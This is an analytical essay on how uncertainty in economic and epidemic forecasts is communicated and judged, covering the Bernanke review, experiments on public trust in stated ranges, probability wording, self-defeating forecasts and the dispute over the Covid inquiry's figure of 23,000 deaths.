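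In July 2023 the Bank's governing body commissioned former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) made 12 recommendations. He told the Bank to scrap the fan charts, which he said had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. He also recommended that the Bank regularly publish alternative scenarios and give less prominence to its central forecast, which took financial markets' expected path for interest rates as given. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he said scenarios would give the public more information about why the Bank had chosen a policy and how well that policy would hold up if the economy behaved differently.

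The OBR's charts for growth and inflation illustrate one weakness of fan charts. Their width is based on past errors and, according to a note, does not reflect current uncertainty. Readers would want to know about that uncertainty during a war that is driving up oil prices.

The Bank said at once that it would accept all 12 recommendations, MNI reported. In January 2026 it published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), a review of past errors that Bernanke had requested. In the February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), most of the committee that sets interest rates still used the central projection as its baseline, with scenarios beside it. In April, after the Iran war began, the Bank published three scenarios and no single forecast, Reuters (2026) reported. It had restored a central projection by July. The November edition of the Bank of England's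 *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presents two scenarios alongside the central projection, one with higher inflation and one with weaker demand, and illustrates how interest rates might respond in each.

Alan Taylor, a committee member, thinks the central forecast still has an important role. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) points out that none of April's three paths was anybody's official best guess. He also argues that a central forecast is itself a "what-if", since it assumes particular paths for energy prices and interest rates. The January evaluation found that changes in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, together with other global factors, explained much of the Bank's worst error on inflation. Taylor thinks it strange to call that error a failure, and compares doing so to marking this week's homework with last week's answer key.

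That is a good defence of the central forecast, but it would be a poor defence of a narrow range around it, because energy prices had jumped before and a forecaster could have allowed for another jump.

Taylor also acknowledges that the central forecast could mislead readers. When the markets' path for interest rates would have taken inflation too far from its target, the committee sometimes adjusted the forecast by judgement to signal where rates ought to go. A reader who took the published figure as simply what the committee expected would have missed that signal.

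Forecasts from the autumn of 2026 gave some support to Bernanke's side. On 28 October the OBR's central forecast had inflation peaking at about 3¾% in early 2027. A week later the Bank of England forecast about 5% by the middle of that year. The OBR had used market energy prices from August and the Bank had used October's, which were much higher, and this probably explains most of the gap. The Bank's forecast would have badly surprised someone who had kept only the OBR's central figure, but not someone who had also read the OBR's "severe shock" scenario, in which inflation peaked at around 6%.

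Still, scenarios without probabilities bring back the problem the British argued about over Omicron, when nobody would say how likely the bad outcomes were. The OBR's 56% comes from the same calculations as its fan charts. If it had published only its energy scenarios, Parliament would know that borrowing in 2027–28 could be £17 billion higher than forecast or £12 billion lower, but not whether the government was likely to meet its rule. Publishing both, as the OBR does, seems better than choosing between them. Bernanke's advice suits a pass-or-fail rule much less well than it suits the Bank, which can change interest rates at its next meeting if the wrong scenario comes true.

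### What a single number is good for

A fiscal rule that referred to a range would barely constrain a chancellor. With outcomes from a £70 billion deficit to a £100 billion surplus all quite possible, the chancellor could defend almost any Budget by pointing to the upper end. Ranges can also excuse inaction, since a mayor who doesn't want to pay for sandbags can point out that the river may stay below 47 feet.

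There is a strong reason not to change the rule to require a given probability of a surplus. The width of the OBR's range would become as political as its central forecast is now, and it is much harder to check. If the rule had required a 70% chance of a surplus, Healey would have needed a margin of about £50 billion on the OBR's figures, and so another £35 billion a year in tax rises or spending cuts. On the simpler calculation from the median error, a margin of about £26 billion would have been enough. Two defensible estimates of the uncertainty lead to Budgets that differ by £24 billion a year.

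A government can set its taxes by the central forecast and still tell voters that it has a 56% chance of meeting its target and a 44% chance of missing it, along with what it would do if it missed. The single number also doesn't have to be the middle of the range. The town in the example needs one height for its dikes, but that height could be 55.6 feet instead of 49. Choosing between them requires someone to decide how much flood risk the town will accept, and a mayor may prefer not to discuss that.

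Politicians and forecasters also suspect that people who hear "56%" will stop listening or trust the forecaster less. Researchers have tested this in experiments.

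## How do readers respond when uncertainty is stated?

In experiments, people trusted a figure almost as much with a range as without one, perhaps partly because they took little notice of how wide the range was. Politicians and forecasters who fear that giving a range will lose them the public's trust are therefore mostly wrong.

### Ranges, warnings and trust

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the estimate with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a written warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

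On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. The sentence, but not the range, also slightly lowered trust in the people who wrote the report.

One explanation is that readers of the sentence had to imagine how wrong the figure might be, while readers of the range could see that it was within about 5%. But a far wider range did no measurable harm in the third experiment either, where the text reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number did fall by about half a point when readers saw the range without the central figure, or saw the same uncertainty written as "±99,000". Adding the word "estimated" did not lower trust, but it did not make readers think the number was less certain either.

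The team also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors to a real article read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but no less trustworthy. These readers already thought well of the statisticians, so the test is weak evidence of how a hostile audience would respond. An experiment on migration figures is better evidence, because it included people who disliked immigration. They trusted the figures less to begin with, but a range affected them no differently from anyone else.

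These numbers all described the present or the recent past. Readers might respond differently to a forecast, because they could forgive uncertainty about the future more easily or trust the number less from the start. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this on 2,309 people in Britain in May 2020. Half read that about 555 people a day had died of Covid-19 in the past week, and half that about 591 a day would die in the coming week. Adding a range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source for either the death count or the forecast. In a larger experiment by the same team, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a hospitalisation rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven.

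Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier, less encouraging Covid-19 experiment in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies by Branden Johnson in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Average trust can stay almost unchanged even when readers are split like this. A minister may reasonably care more about the people who are put off, especially if they are the most likely to ignore the advice.

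### The width of the range

In an experiment, Kerr and colleagues showed some British readers a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, and showed others the same forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081. Although the top of the range was almost three times the bottom, the readers who saw it rated the forecast as no more uncertain than did those who saw 591 alone.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure. This made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. The researchers suggest that people could not tell whether the range was wide because they had nothing to compare it with. Readers may also assume some uncertainty even when none is stated. In the British experiment, people who saw no range still thought the forecast was less certain than the current death rate.

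Both explanations make the findings on trust less reassuring. In an exploratory analysis of the migration experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty lowered trust only to the extent that it made readers see the number as uncertain. If a range doesn't lower trust, then, readers may not have taken it in. If so, a chancellor could announce that the 2029–30 budget balance will probably lie between a £70 billion deficit and a £100 billion surplus and lose hardly any credibility, while most listeners would still think of a £15 billion surplus.

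### Salting the roads

People use information about uncertainty better when it is given as the probability of the event they have to make a decision about. The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, which adapted a task that Roulston and colleagues devised in 2006. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's doctoral thesis (2014), describes the experiments in detail. Students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty.

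Salting the roads costs $1,000, and leaving them unsalted costs $6,000 if they freeze. Salting is therefore cheaper on average when the probability of freezing is above 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%.

In the first experiment, 304 students made this choice on 120 simulated nights for a small cash prize based on their performance. One group saw only the forecast temperature. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The last group got a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% rule. The table gives the results for students who had the more accurate forecasts first. Losses are nightly averages relative to the best possible policy, calculated from the probabilities to remove the effect of luck.

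| Shown with the temperature | Avoidable loss per night | Trust in the forecast (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 |
| Advice to salt or not | $293 | 2.2 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Chance of freezing, as days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

Showing the probability as a percentage reduced the avoidable loss by about a third, and people trusted the forecast more. Results did not differ significantly between the two ways of writing the probability. Students who saw it in either form also responded to its size, salting on 16% of nights when the chance of freezing was below the 17% threshold and on 77% of nights when it was above. The advice had no significant effect, although anyone who followed it every night would have played perfectly. In a second experiment, a different group of students got an explanation of the arithmetic behind the advice, but their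 decisions were still no better overall than with the temperature alone.

The probabilities had one bad effect. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students should have salted, but those who saw the percentage failed to do so 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance sounds small to somebody who hasn't compared the two costs, and only two of the 226 students whose strategies LeClerc analysed mentioned doing so. This is a serious problem for emergency warnings because the danger is often bad enough to justify acting at a low probability, yet a mayor who hears that the river has a 16% chance of topping the dikes may feel reassured.

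The benefit of seeing probabilities also disappeared when students had the less accurate forecasts first. Those who saw probabilities did no better than the others and trusted the forecasts no more, even after the forecasts improved. Forecasters often have to start with less accurate forecasts, as they did with each new wave of Covid-19 cases.

Adding advice to the probability might get people to act at 20%. LeClerc tested the combination on another 178 students, who made better decisions than a group that saw only the temperature, and he calls this compelling evidence for combining the two. But nobody in that experiment saw the probability without the advice, so it can't show what the advice contributed. An earlier conference abstract, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), reported that the combination did no better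 than probabilities alone.

### What "very likely" means to a reader

Many official bodies express probabilities in words. In its statement of March 2020, for instance, SPI-M-O called some outcomes "likely" and others "very unlikely". The IPCC also gives each term a probability range. On its likelihood scale, "virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "likely" 66–100%. The terms for improbable outcomes mirror these, so "very unlikely" means 0–10%. Other institutions define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the IPCC's scale with NATO's, on which "likely" means 60–90%.

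The IPCC also has a confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high". It describes how good the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree, not how probable an outcome is. A scientist can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but might have low confidence in a 95% chance of drought if that figure came from a single model with a poor record.

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested whether readers understand likelihood terms as the IPCC defines them. In an early study, reported by Dialogue Earth, 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, including one stating that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. Budescu, Por and colleagues later repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements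 around the world*. Only a small minority gave "very likely" its official meaning of over 90%, and most put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University. Those readers would think the statement had about a 30% chance of being wrong, when the scientists meant 10% at most.

Readers also tend to take the scale's terms for improbable events to mean higher probabilities than the scale defines. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency, describes this error, and the opposite one for probable events, as a pull towards the middle. Scientists therefore seem less sure than they are, whether they call an event likely or unlikely. Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were.

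Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numbers are printed beside them, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. A table of definitions elsewhere in the report helps much less. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared several ways of giving 924 people the definitions that American intelligence agencies use. People's interpretations matched the official ones 32% of the time with no definitions and 66% of the time with the numbers in brackets in the sentence. Letting people click or hover to see the definitions made little difference.

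A third of the readings were still wrong even when the sentence included the number. Some participants may have been giving their own opinion of how probable the event was instead of interpreting what the writer meant. If so, there was less misunderstanding than it seems, but the statement failed to persuade those participants.

Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print numerical ranges beside its verbal terms and to narrow them where the data allow, for example "Likely (65%–75%)". The official range for "likely" extends to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely", and a narrower range would tell readers more.

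Trained experts in the same field can also disagree about what the words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought that "triggering is likely" meant that eight slopes in 100 would avalanche. Using "likely" for such a low figure makes some sense for avalanches, because an 8% chance of being buried is very high for an afternoon's skiing. But a reader who looks up the word in a general scale will badly misunderstand the forecast.

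There is less evidence about the confidence scale. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* used a version of the salting task that showed people the possible temperatures as equally probable dots, along with the forecaster's stated confidence. Participants used both, and chose more cautiously when that confidence was low. This supports Nguyen's advice that modellers should attach a level of confidence to their results. But readers who use both may count the same doubt twice. If a modeller has already widened her range because she distrusts the model, she needs to say so, or a careful reader will widen it again.

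### Medians, bands and bundles of curves

During the pandemic, most officials saw uncertainty presented in a chart. These charts usually showed the median of many model runs as a line, with a shaded band around it. In *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021) warn that this design can badly understate the peak of an epidemic. Suppose three runs each peak at 1,000 patients, one in March, one in April and one in May, and each has only 200 patients in the other two months. The median is 200 in every month. A hospital manager who plans for the median will be 800 beds short in the peak month, whichever run proves correct.

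McCabe and colleagues prefer to plot individual model runs and report the quantity a decision depends on. They compared two strategies for controlling an epidemic, one with restrictions on fixed dates and one with restrictions triggered by the number of patients in intensive care. The median curves looked very similar, but with 1,500 intensive care beds, demand exceeded capacity in 50% of runs under the first strategy and 70% under the second. Their proposal is sensible, but they did not test it on readers.

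Lace Padilla and colleagues tested charts on the public, using several Covid-19 forecasts on one display. Trust rose as the chart showed more forecasts, up to between six and nine, and then levelled off. People put the most trust in simpler charts, including one that showed a single forecast with a 95% band. However, that chart was also the most likely to make them predict the trend in deaths incorrectly. A modeller who chose a chart by how much people trusted it could therefore choose one that misled them.

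The same caution applies to asking officials what they like. In *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) used their 27 interviews in 13 countries to find out which charts had worked during the pandemic. Almost everyone wanted simple ones. Interviewees also liked scenarios side by side on the same scale, and horizontal lines marking limits such as the number of intensive care beds.

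Modelling teams disagreed about whether to show officials a median line. Several teams stopped drawing one because officials fixed on its exact values. "We refused to show anyone a median!" said one interviewee. Modellers in New Zealand settled on showing 10 to 15 individual model runs instead, and Australian modellers did something similar. In South Korea, by contrast, officials who saw several estimates during the Delta wave wanted to know whether cases were going up or down, so the modellers switched to a single best estimate for Omicron. Decision-makers in Hong Kong and mainland China also found wide intervals confusing and asked what the results meant for policy.

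South Korea may have been right, since in the unemployment experiment a range lowered trust only when it lacked a central figure. But the experiment tested a sentence in a news story, so it doesn't settle the question for charts in briefings. The Australian practice of adding a table with the probability of exceeding a threshold avoids much of the dispute, because it gives officials the kind of number that helped the students in the salt experiment, whether or not the chart has a central line.

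The interviewees were recalling what seemed to work, and 15 of the 27 were modellers describing their audience. Hadley and colleagues did not test whether anybody read the charts correctly, and they recommend surveys that would. Christen and colleagues asked people in richer and poorer countries what gave them confidence in a forecast, and found that what officials want also varies with where they work.

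### Do officials read evidence as the public does?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, and they had little to lose if they were wrong. A student who chose not to salt the roads, for example, lost a few dollars at most. An official who is wrong may lose a job, and will probably be blamed more for a disaster than for an unnecessary precaution. That could make officials read forecasts more carefully, or look for the number that is easiest to defend.

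Professional training seems to help a little. In *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, 462 people did the salting task, about three-quarters of them medical students or doctors. The medical group's decisions had an expected cost of $1,022 a night, against $1,061 for everyone else. Doctors are used to weighing risks, but the medical group also differed from the others in age and education, so training may not explain the lower cost.

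The most direct evidence on policymakers comes from Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, who worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked policymakers to predict a development programme's effect, showed them study results, and asked again. The policymakers paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, and they changed their minds more in response to good news than bad.

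An invented example shows how the policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study should have updated their expectations. An official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. A new study finds 10 points. The standard rule is to weight each estimate by 1 ÷ (standard deviation)². If the study's standard deviation is 1 point, it gets 90% of the weight, and the official should now expect 9.5. If it is 6 points, the study gets 20%, and she should expect 6. An official who ignores the study's uncertainty will move equally far in both cases. If an equally precise study had found no effect, she should have lowered her estimate by as much as she raised it for the 10-point result, but the policymakers tended to lower theirs by less.

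Officials, then, appear to make much the same mistake as the public about the width of an interval. The comparison is loose, because the public were judging how uncertain a statistic was, while the officials were revising their beliefs about a programme. The officials were also reading evaluations of past programmes rather than forecasts. Still, the comparison gives modellers little reason to hope that a minister will learn more from an interval than a newspaper reader does. The preference for good news may be stronger with forecasts, because a forecast's range usually includes an outcome the minister would like to believe.

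Unlike participants in an experiment, officials can ask someone to explain. Hadley and colleagues found that these explanations usually pass through several people, each of whom has to put the result into words the next can repeat. Interviewees in Britain and Uganda said that policymakers had understood doubling times more easily than R because doubling times required no extra knowledge, though Vallance's notes show that Boris Johnson struggled with them.

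## How can a forecast be judged when it changes what happens?

An official who understands a forecast and acts on it may make it wrong. A high forecast followed by a low outcome can therefore mean that the warning worked or that the model was bad, and an evaluator can't tell which from the size of the error.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

Suppose an outbreak follows this rule:

cases = 10,000 − 0.6 × (published forecast)

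Suppose 10,000 people would fall ill if no forecast were published, and that publishing one frightens people into being more careful, which prevents six cases for every ten forecast. If a modeller forecasts 10,000 cases, only 4,000 people fall ill, so her forecast is 6,000 too high. If she forecasts 6,250 instead, people's caution prevents 3,750 cases, and her forecast is exactly right. But 2,250 more people fall ill than if she had published the inaccurate forecast.

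A self-fulfilling forecast works the other way. Suppose 100 petrol stations would run dry next week if nobody mentioned a shortage, and that for every station forecast to run dry, worried drivers empty another 0.8. A forecast of 500 then leads to 100 + 0.8 × 500 = 500 dry stations. It is perfectly accurate, and it caused 400 of them. Financial models can have a similar effect. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research on the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options, which "made itself true" because traders changed their behaviour to follow it. (Some people worry that forecasts of powerful AI could hasten a race in the same way.)

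Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised these effects in 2020 under the name performative prediction. They proposed a standard called performative stability, which a forecast meets if it is still accurate after people have acted on it. In the outbreak example, only a forecast of 6,250 cases is stable. A modeller who faced the same outbreak every year could approach that number by publishing the previous year's outcome as her forecast. If she started with 10,000, she would next publish 4,000, then 7,600, then 5,440, getting closer to 6,250 each year. This works because each extra case in the forecast leads people to prevent less than one real case. If it led them to prevent more than one, the forecasts would move further from 6,250 each year.

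Stability is a poor aim for a public warning, though. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to treating these effects as a technical problem that ends when the modeller finds an equilibrium, and the example supports the objection. A minister who wants to minimise illness will prefer the inaccurate forecast of 10,000 to the accurate 6,250, and will prefer 15,000 to both, since it leads to only 1,000 cases. But he can't exaggerate for long, because the 0.6 response depends on people believing the ministry. If one false alarm halves it to 0.3, the next forecast of 10,000 will be followed by 7,000 cases.

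Good calibration is not enough to show that a forecast is good either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated to the outcomes he influences and still have the largest possible error. For example, a forecaster might be so trusted that a bank's chance of collapse is always whatever he announces. If he announces 0% for every bank, none collapses. If he announces 50%, half of them do. His stated probabilities match events in both cases, but in the second he has caused half the banks to fail and still could not say which ones would.

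*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats releasing a prediction as an intervention, like giving a patient a drug. An evaluator therefore wants to know what would have happened with a different forecast, which a single outbreak can't show. Suppose the modeller publishes a forecast of 10,000 cases and sees 4,000. People may have responded as the rule above describes, or her model may have been bad and 4,000 people would have fallen ill whatever she published. A forecast of 5,000 would separate the two explanations, because it would lead to 7,000 cases under the first and 4,000 under the second, but no ministry is going to vary its warnings during an epidemic to run that test.

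### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

In September 2014 the US CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by late January 2015 without further intervention or changes in people's behaviour. Health authorities recorded about 28,600 cases in the whole epidemic, including those in Guinea. CDC officials defended the estimate as a call to act, and governments sent money, staff and soldiers to build treatment centres.

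The usual comparison of these two figures is a little unfair to the CDC. Its modellers estimated 550,000 reported cases and multiplied that by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones, while the 28,600 includes only reported cases. Even the 550,000 was about 19 times the outcome. The modellers also published a second scenario, in which about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or otherwise kept from infecting others by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by late January.

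The officials' defence may be right, but any modeller whose forecast was far too high could offer it. It needs evidence that would look different if the model had been bad.

The first few weeks after a warning provide some evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. Ebola can take up to three weeks to cause symptoms, so many of the people who fell ill soon after the CDC published its estimate had caught the virus before anyone could respond to the warning. If cases in those weeks were already far below the forecast, the warning can't be the reason.

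In Liberia, new cases were already falling when most of the US-built treatment centres opened, so those centres cannot have started the decline. Safer burials and people's own fear of the disease probably did more. That is consistent with the scenario, which assumed that people would not change their behaviour. But it weakens the claim that the warning caused the decline, because Liberians who had watched neighbours die had reason to be careful without an American estimate.

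A modeller can also rerun the model with the actual response included. If the model still produces hundreds of thousands of cases, something else was wrong with it. A good match with the recorded cases is weaker evidence that the model was right, because a modeller who already knows the outcome can adjust doubtful assumptions until the model reproduces it. Stronger evidence would be cases following the original curve in districts where no help arrived and people did not change their behaviour, but such districts are hard to find with a disease as frightening as Ebola.

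The CDC's estimate may well have helped raise money and attention. But the timing in Liberia makes it implausible that the warning accounts for most of the gap between 1.4 million and 28,600.

### Testing projections where their assumptions held

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has tried a more systematic test. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022. In nearly every round, four to nine teams modelled the same four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

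To test the models, Howerton and colleagues needed to remove errors that arose only because a scenario's assumptions had not come true. They first discarded every week after a variant the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant in the United States, which removed 79 of the 400 projection weeks. From the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants came closest to events, or two if they could not choose between them. This left 31% of the original material.

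Suppose two scenarios assumed final vaccine coverage of 70% and 80%, and actual coverage reached 78%. The evaluators would score the second projection and ignore the first, no matter how close the first came to the actual number of deaths. In half of the 14 rounds, an unanticipated variant ended the evaluation early, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub cancelled another round before release because Omicron had already made it obsolete.

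The table shows how the hub's ensemble did in the remaining weeks. An error below 1 means the ensemble had a better weighted interval score than the alternative.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage for the median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
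| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The ensemble clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. It did worse than the four-week forecasts, but those forecasters usually had much more recent data. In their abstract, Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage as "near target levels", which is generous because the intervals missed about 20% of outcomes instead of 5%, even after the evaluators removed the weeks in which the scenarios were most obviously wrong.

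The ensemble was also poor at predicting increases. It correctly identified whether cases, admissions and deaths were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses, and it identified only 24% of the increases. It missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right. It did well on the first Omicron wave, when the modellers had early data from South Africa.

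Selecting scenarios in this way did not fully separate good models from lucky ones. If the models were sound and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, those scenarios should have scored best. They did in only 57% of the comparisons, so the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing scenarios after the event can favour the hub over ordinary forecasters, who get only one attempt. They suggest that modellers could instead correct the assumptions in old projections and rerun them.

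The test has a bigger gap when it comes to self-defeating forecasts. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the scenarios' assumptions about restrictions such as closures and mask rules, so they could screen out a projection because the virus had changed, but not because a governor had read it and closed the bars. A minister choosing between policies also needs to know the difference between two scenarios, but the method can't check whether that difference was right because at most one of the two can happen.

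### The 23,000 deaths

Britain's Covid-19 inquiry faced this last problem when it tried to judge the timing of the first lockdown. In the executive summary of her report, Hallett wrote that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. She was presenting a counterfactual as a fact, though she had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts.

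The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The Imperial College team, which included Neil Ferguson, built a compartmental model with age groups, care homes and the stages of hospital treatment. They fitted it separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using data on deaths, admissions, bed occupancy, virus tests and antibodies up to 2 December 2020. Then they reran the fitted model with different lockdown dates.

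The model gave 48,600 deaths by 1 July with the real dates, 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400) with the lockdown a week earlier, and 132,800 with the lockdown a week later. In the model, locking down a week earlier therefore reduced deaths by 23,000, or by about 10,000 to 33,000 if the ends of the range are subtracted from 48,600. A week made such a large difference because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the inquiry that his team's best estimate of the doubling time in mid-March was about four days. An epidemic that doubles every four days more than triples in a week.

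The team noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune by the autumn. The figure of 23,000 doesn't account for this because it only covers deaths up to 1 July. Ferguson's statement partly addresses this by estimating that deaths up to the end of November would have been 48% lower, even after allowing for a slightly faster autumn wave. The inquiry seems to have attached that percentage to the wrong period, but this makes little difference, since the published figures give a 47% reduction in deaths up to 1 July.

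On 19 February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation raised two other objections in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026). It said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated confidence in the result, and that the inquiry had misdescribed what the model compared. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model started both the mandatory lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures that the government had announced on 16 March a week earlier. Knock and colleagues had not made this explicit in their paper.

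An example shows why the second objection matters. Suppose infections doubled every four days before the voluntary measures and every eight days (an invented figure) between those measures and the lockdown. Introducing both steps a week earlier would mean about 70% fewer infections when the lockdown began. Moving only the lockdown forward, to replace the voluntary measures on 16 March, would mean about 45% fewer. The inquiry therefore probably credited the lockdown with preventing some deaths that earlier voluntary measures would have prevented.

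The inquiry's secretary replied the same day in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive and blamed condensing an 800-page report into a short summary. He pointed out that the inquiry had written in the main report that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to an "estimated" reduction. He promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He did not withdraw the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

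That answers the first objection well. On the second, Connah replied only that the paper had been unclear and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". The paper's lack of clarity excuses the original mistake, but it does not justify still describing the 23,000 as the effect of the lockdown alone. The problem also appears outside the executive summary, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, which uses the words "Modelling shows", again with no range.

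### Is the estimate itself any good?

Humpherson wrote that he was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions and that it would be inappropriate for him to do so. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, went further a few days later. They argued that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled history (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). In their view, the model depends on assumptions that nobody can test, such as how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions, and it mixes the effects of legal restrictions and voluntary changes in behaviour. A precise number then makes the deaths look like the certain result of somebody's decision.

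Johnston also reports Heneghan and Jefferson's complaint that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed, replicated study in a scientific journal. This is mostly wrong, since Knock and colleagues published the modelling in *Science Translational Medicine* in July 2021. Heneghan and Jefferson have a better point about replication, because two statisticians rebuilt the model and came to very different conclusions.

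Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R &lt; 1 before the English lockdowns?*, examined the version of the Imperial team's model released in 2020. It allowed the trend in transmission to change only on 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements, and transmission had to follow a straight line between them. Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve that followed the data more closely. They also corrected the assumed times from infection to symptoms and from symptoms to hospital, using values from the papers the Imperial team had cited. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown of March 2020.

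They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to say how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. A model can fit what happened and still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, because several explanations may fit the same data. The Imperial model has no separate term for the weather or for voluntary caution. If either reduced transmission in late March, the model's estimate of the lockdown's effect will include that reduction, and changing the lockdown date will then appear to shift the whole reduction.

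Wood and Wit write that their result does not mean lockdowns had no effect, and that other measures may have been much more effective than the Imperial team implied. They kept most of the original model's structure, so their estimate of when infections began to fall depends on that structure.

The inquiry might have satisfied the regulator by writing that, in one model, bringing all the March measures forward by a week reduced first-wave deaths in England by about 23,000, with a range of roughly 10,000 to 33,000. Wood and Wit would still object, because they do not think the model can support any such number. Neither the inquiry's admission about "established" nor the regulator's letter shows whether they are right.

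The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Whatever stopped the epidemic from growing in March, whether law, advice or fear, would have left fewer people infected if it had happened a week earlier. This holds even if Wood and Wit are right about when infections began to fall. It supports earlier action in general better than it supports an earlier *mandatory* lockdown, which is what the inquiry said the government should have imposed. Ferguson told the inquiry that we will never know whether a more voluntary approach could have controlled the epidemic in Britain.

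Imposing measures earlier also doesn't mean that people will be as afraid when the measures begin. By 23 March people had seen a week of alarming news, including Report 9, and many had already cut down on travel and social contact. A week earlier they had seen fewer deaths and fewer forecasts. The Imperial model assumes that they would still have responded to the same measures in the same way, and neither its fit to the data nor its 95% range can show whether that assumption is right.

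## When is an uncertain forecast good enough to act on?

Governments usually have to act before anyone can settle an argument like the one over the 23,000 deaths. Often they don't need it settled, because even a very uncertain forecast can show which option is better. Whether it does depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost-loss rule

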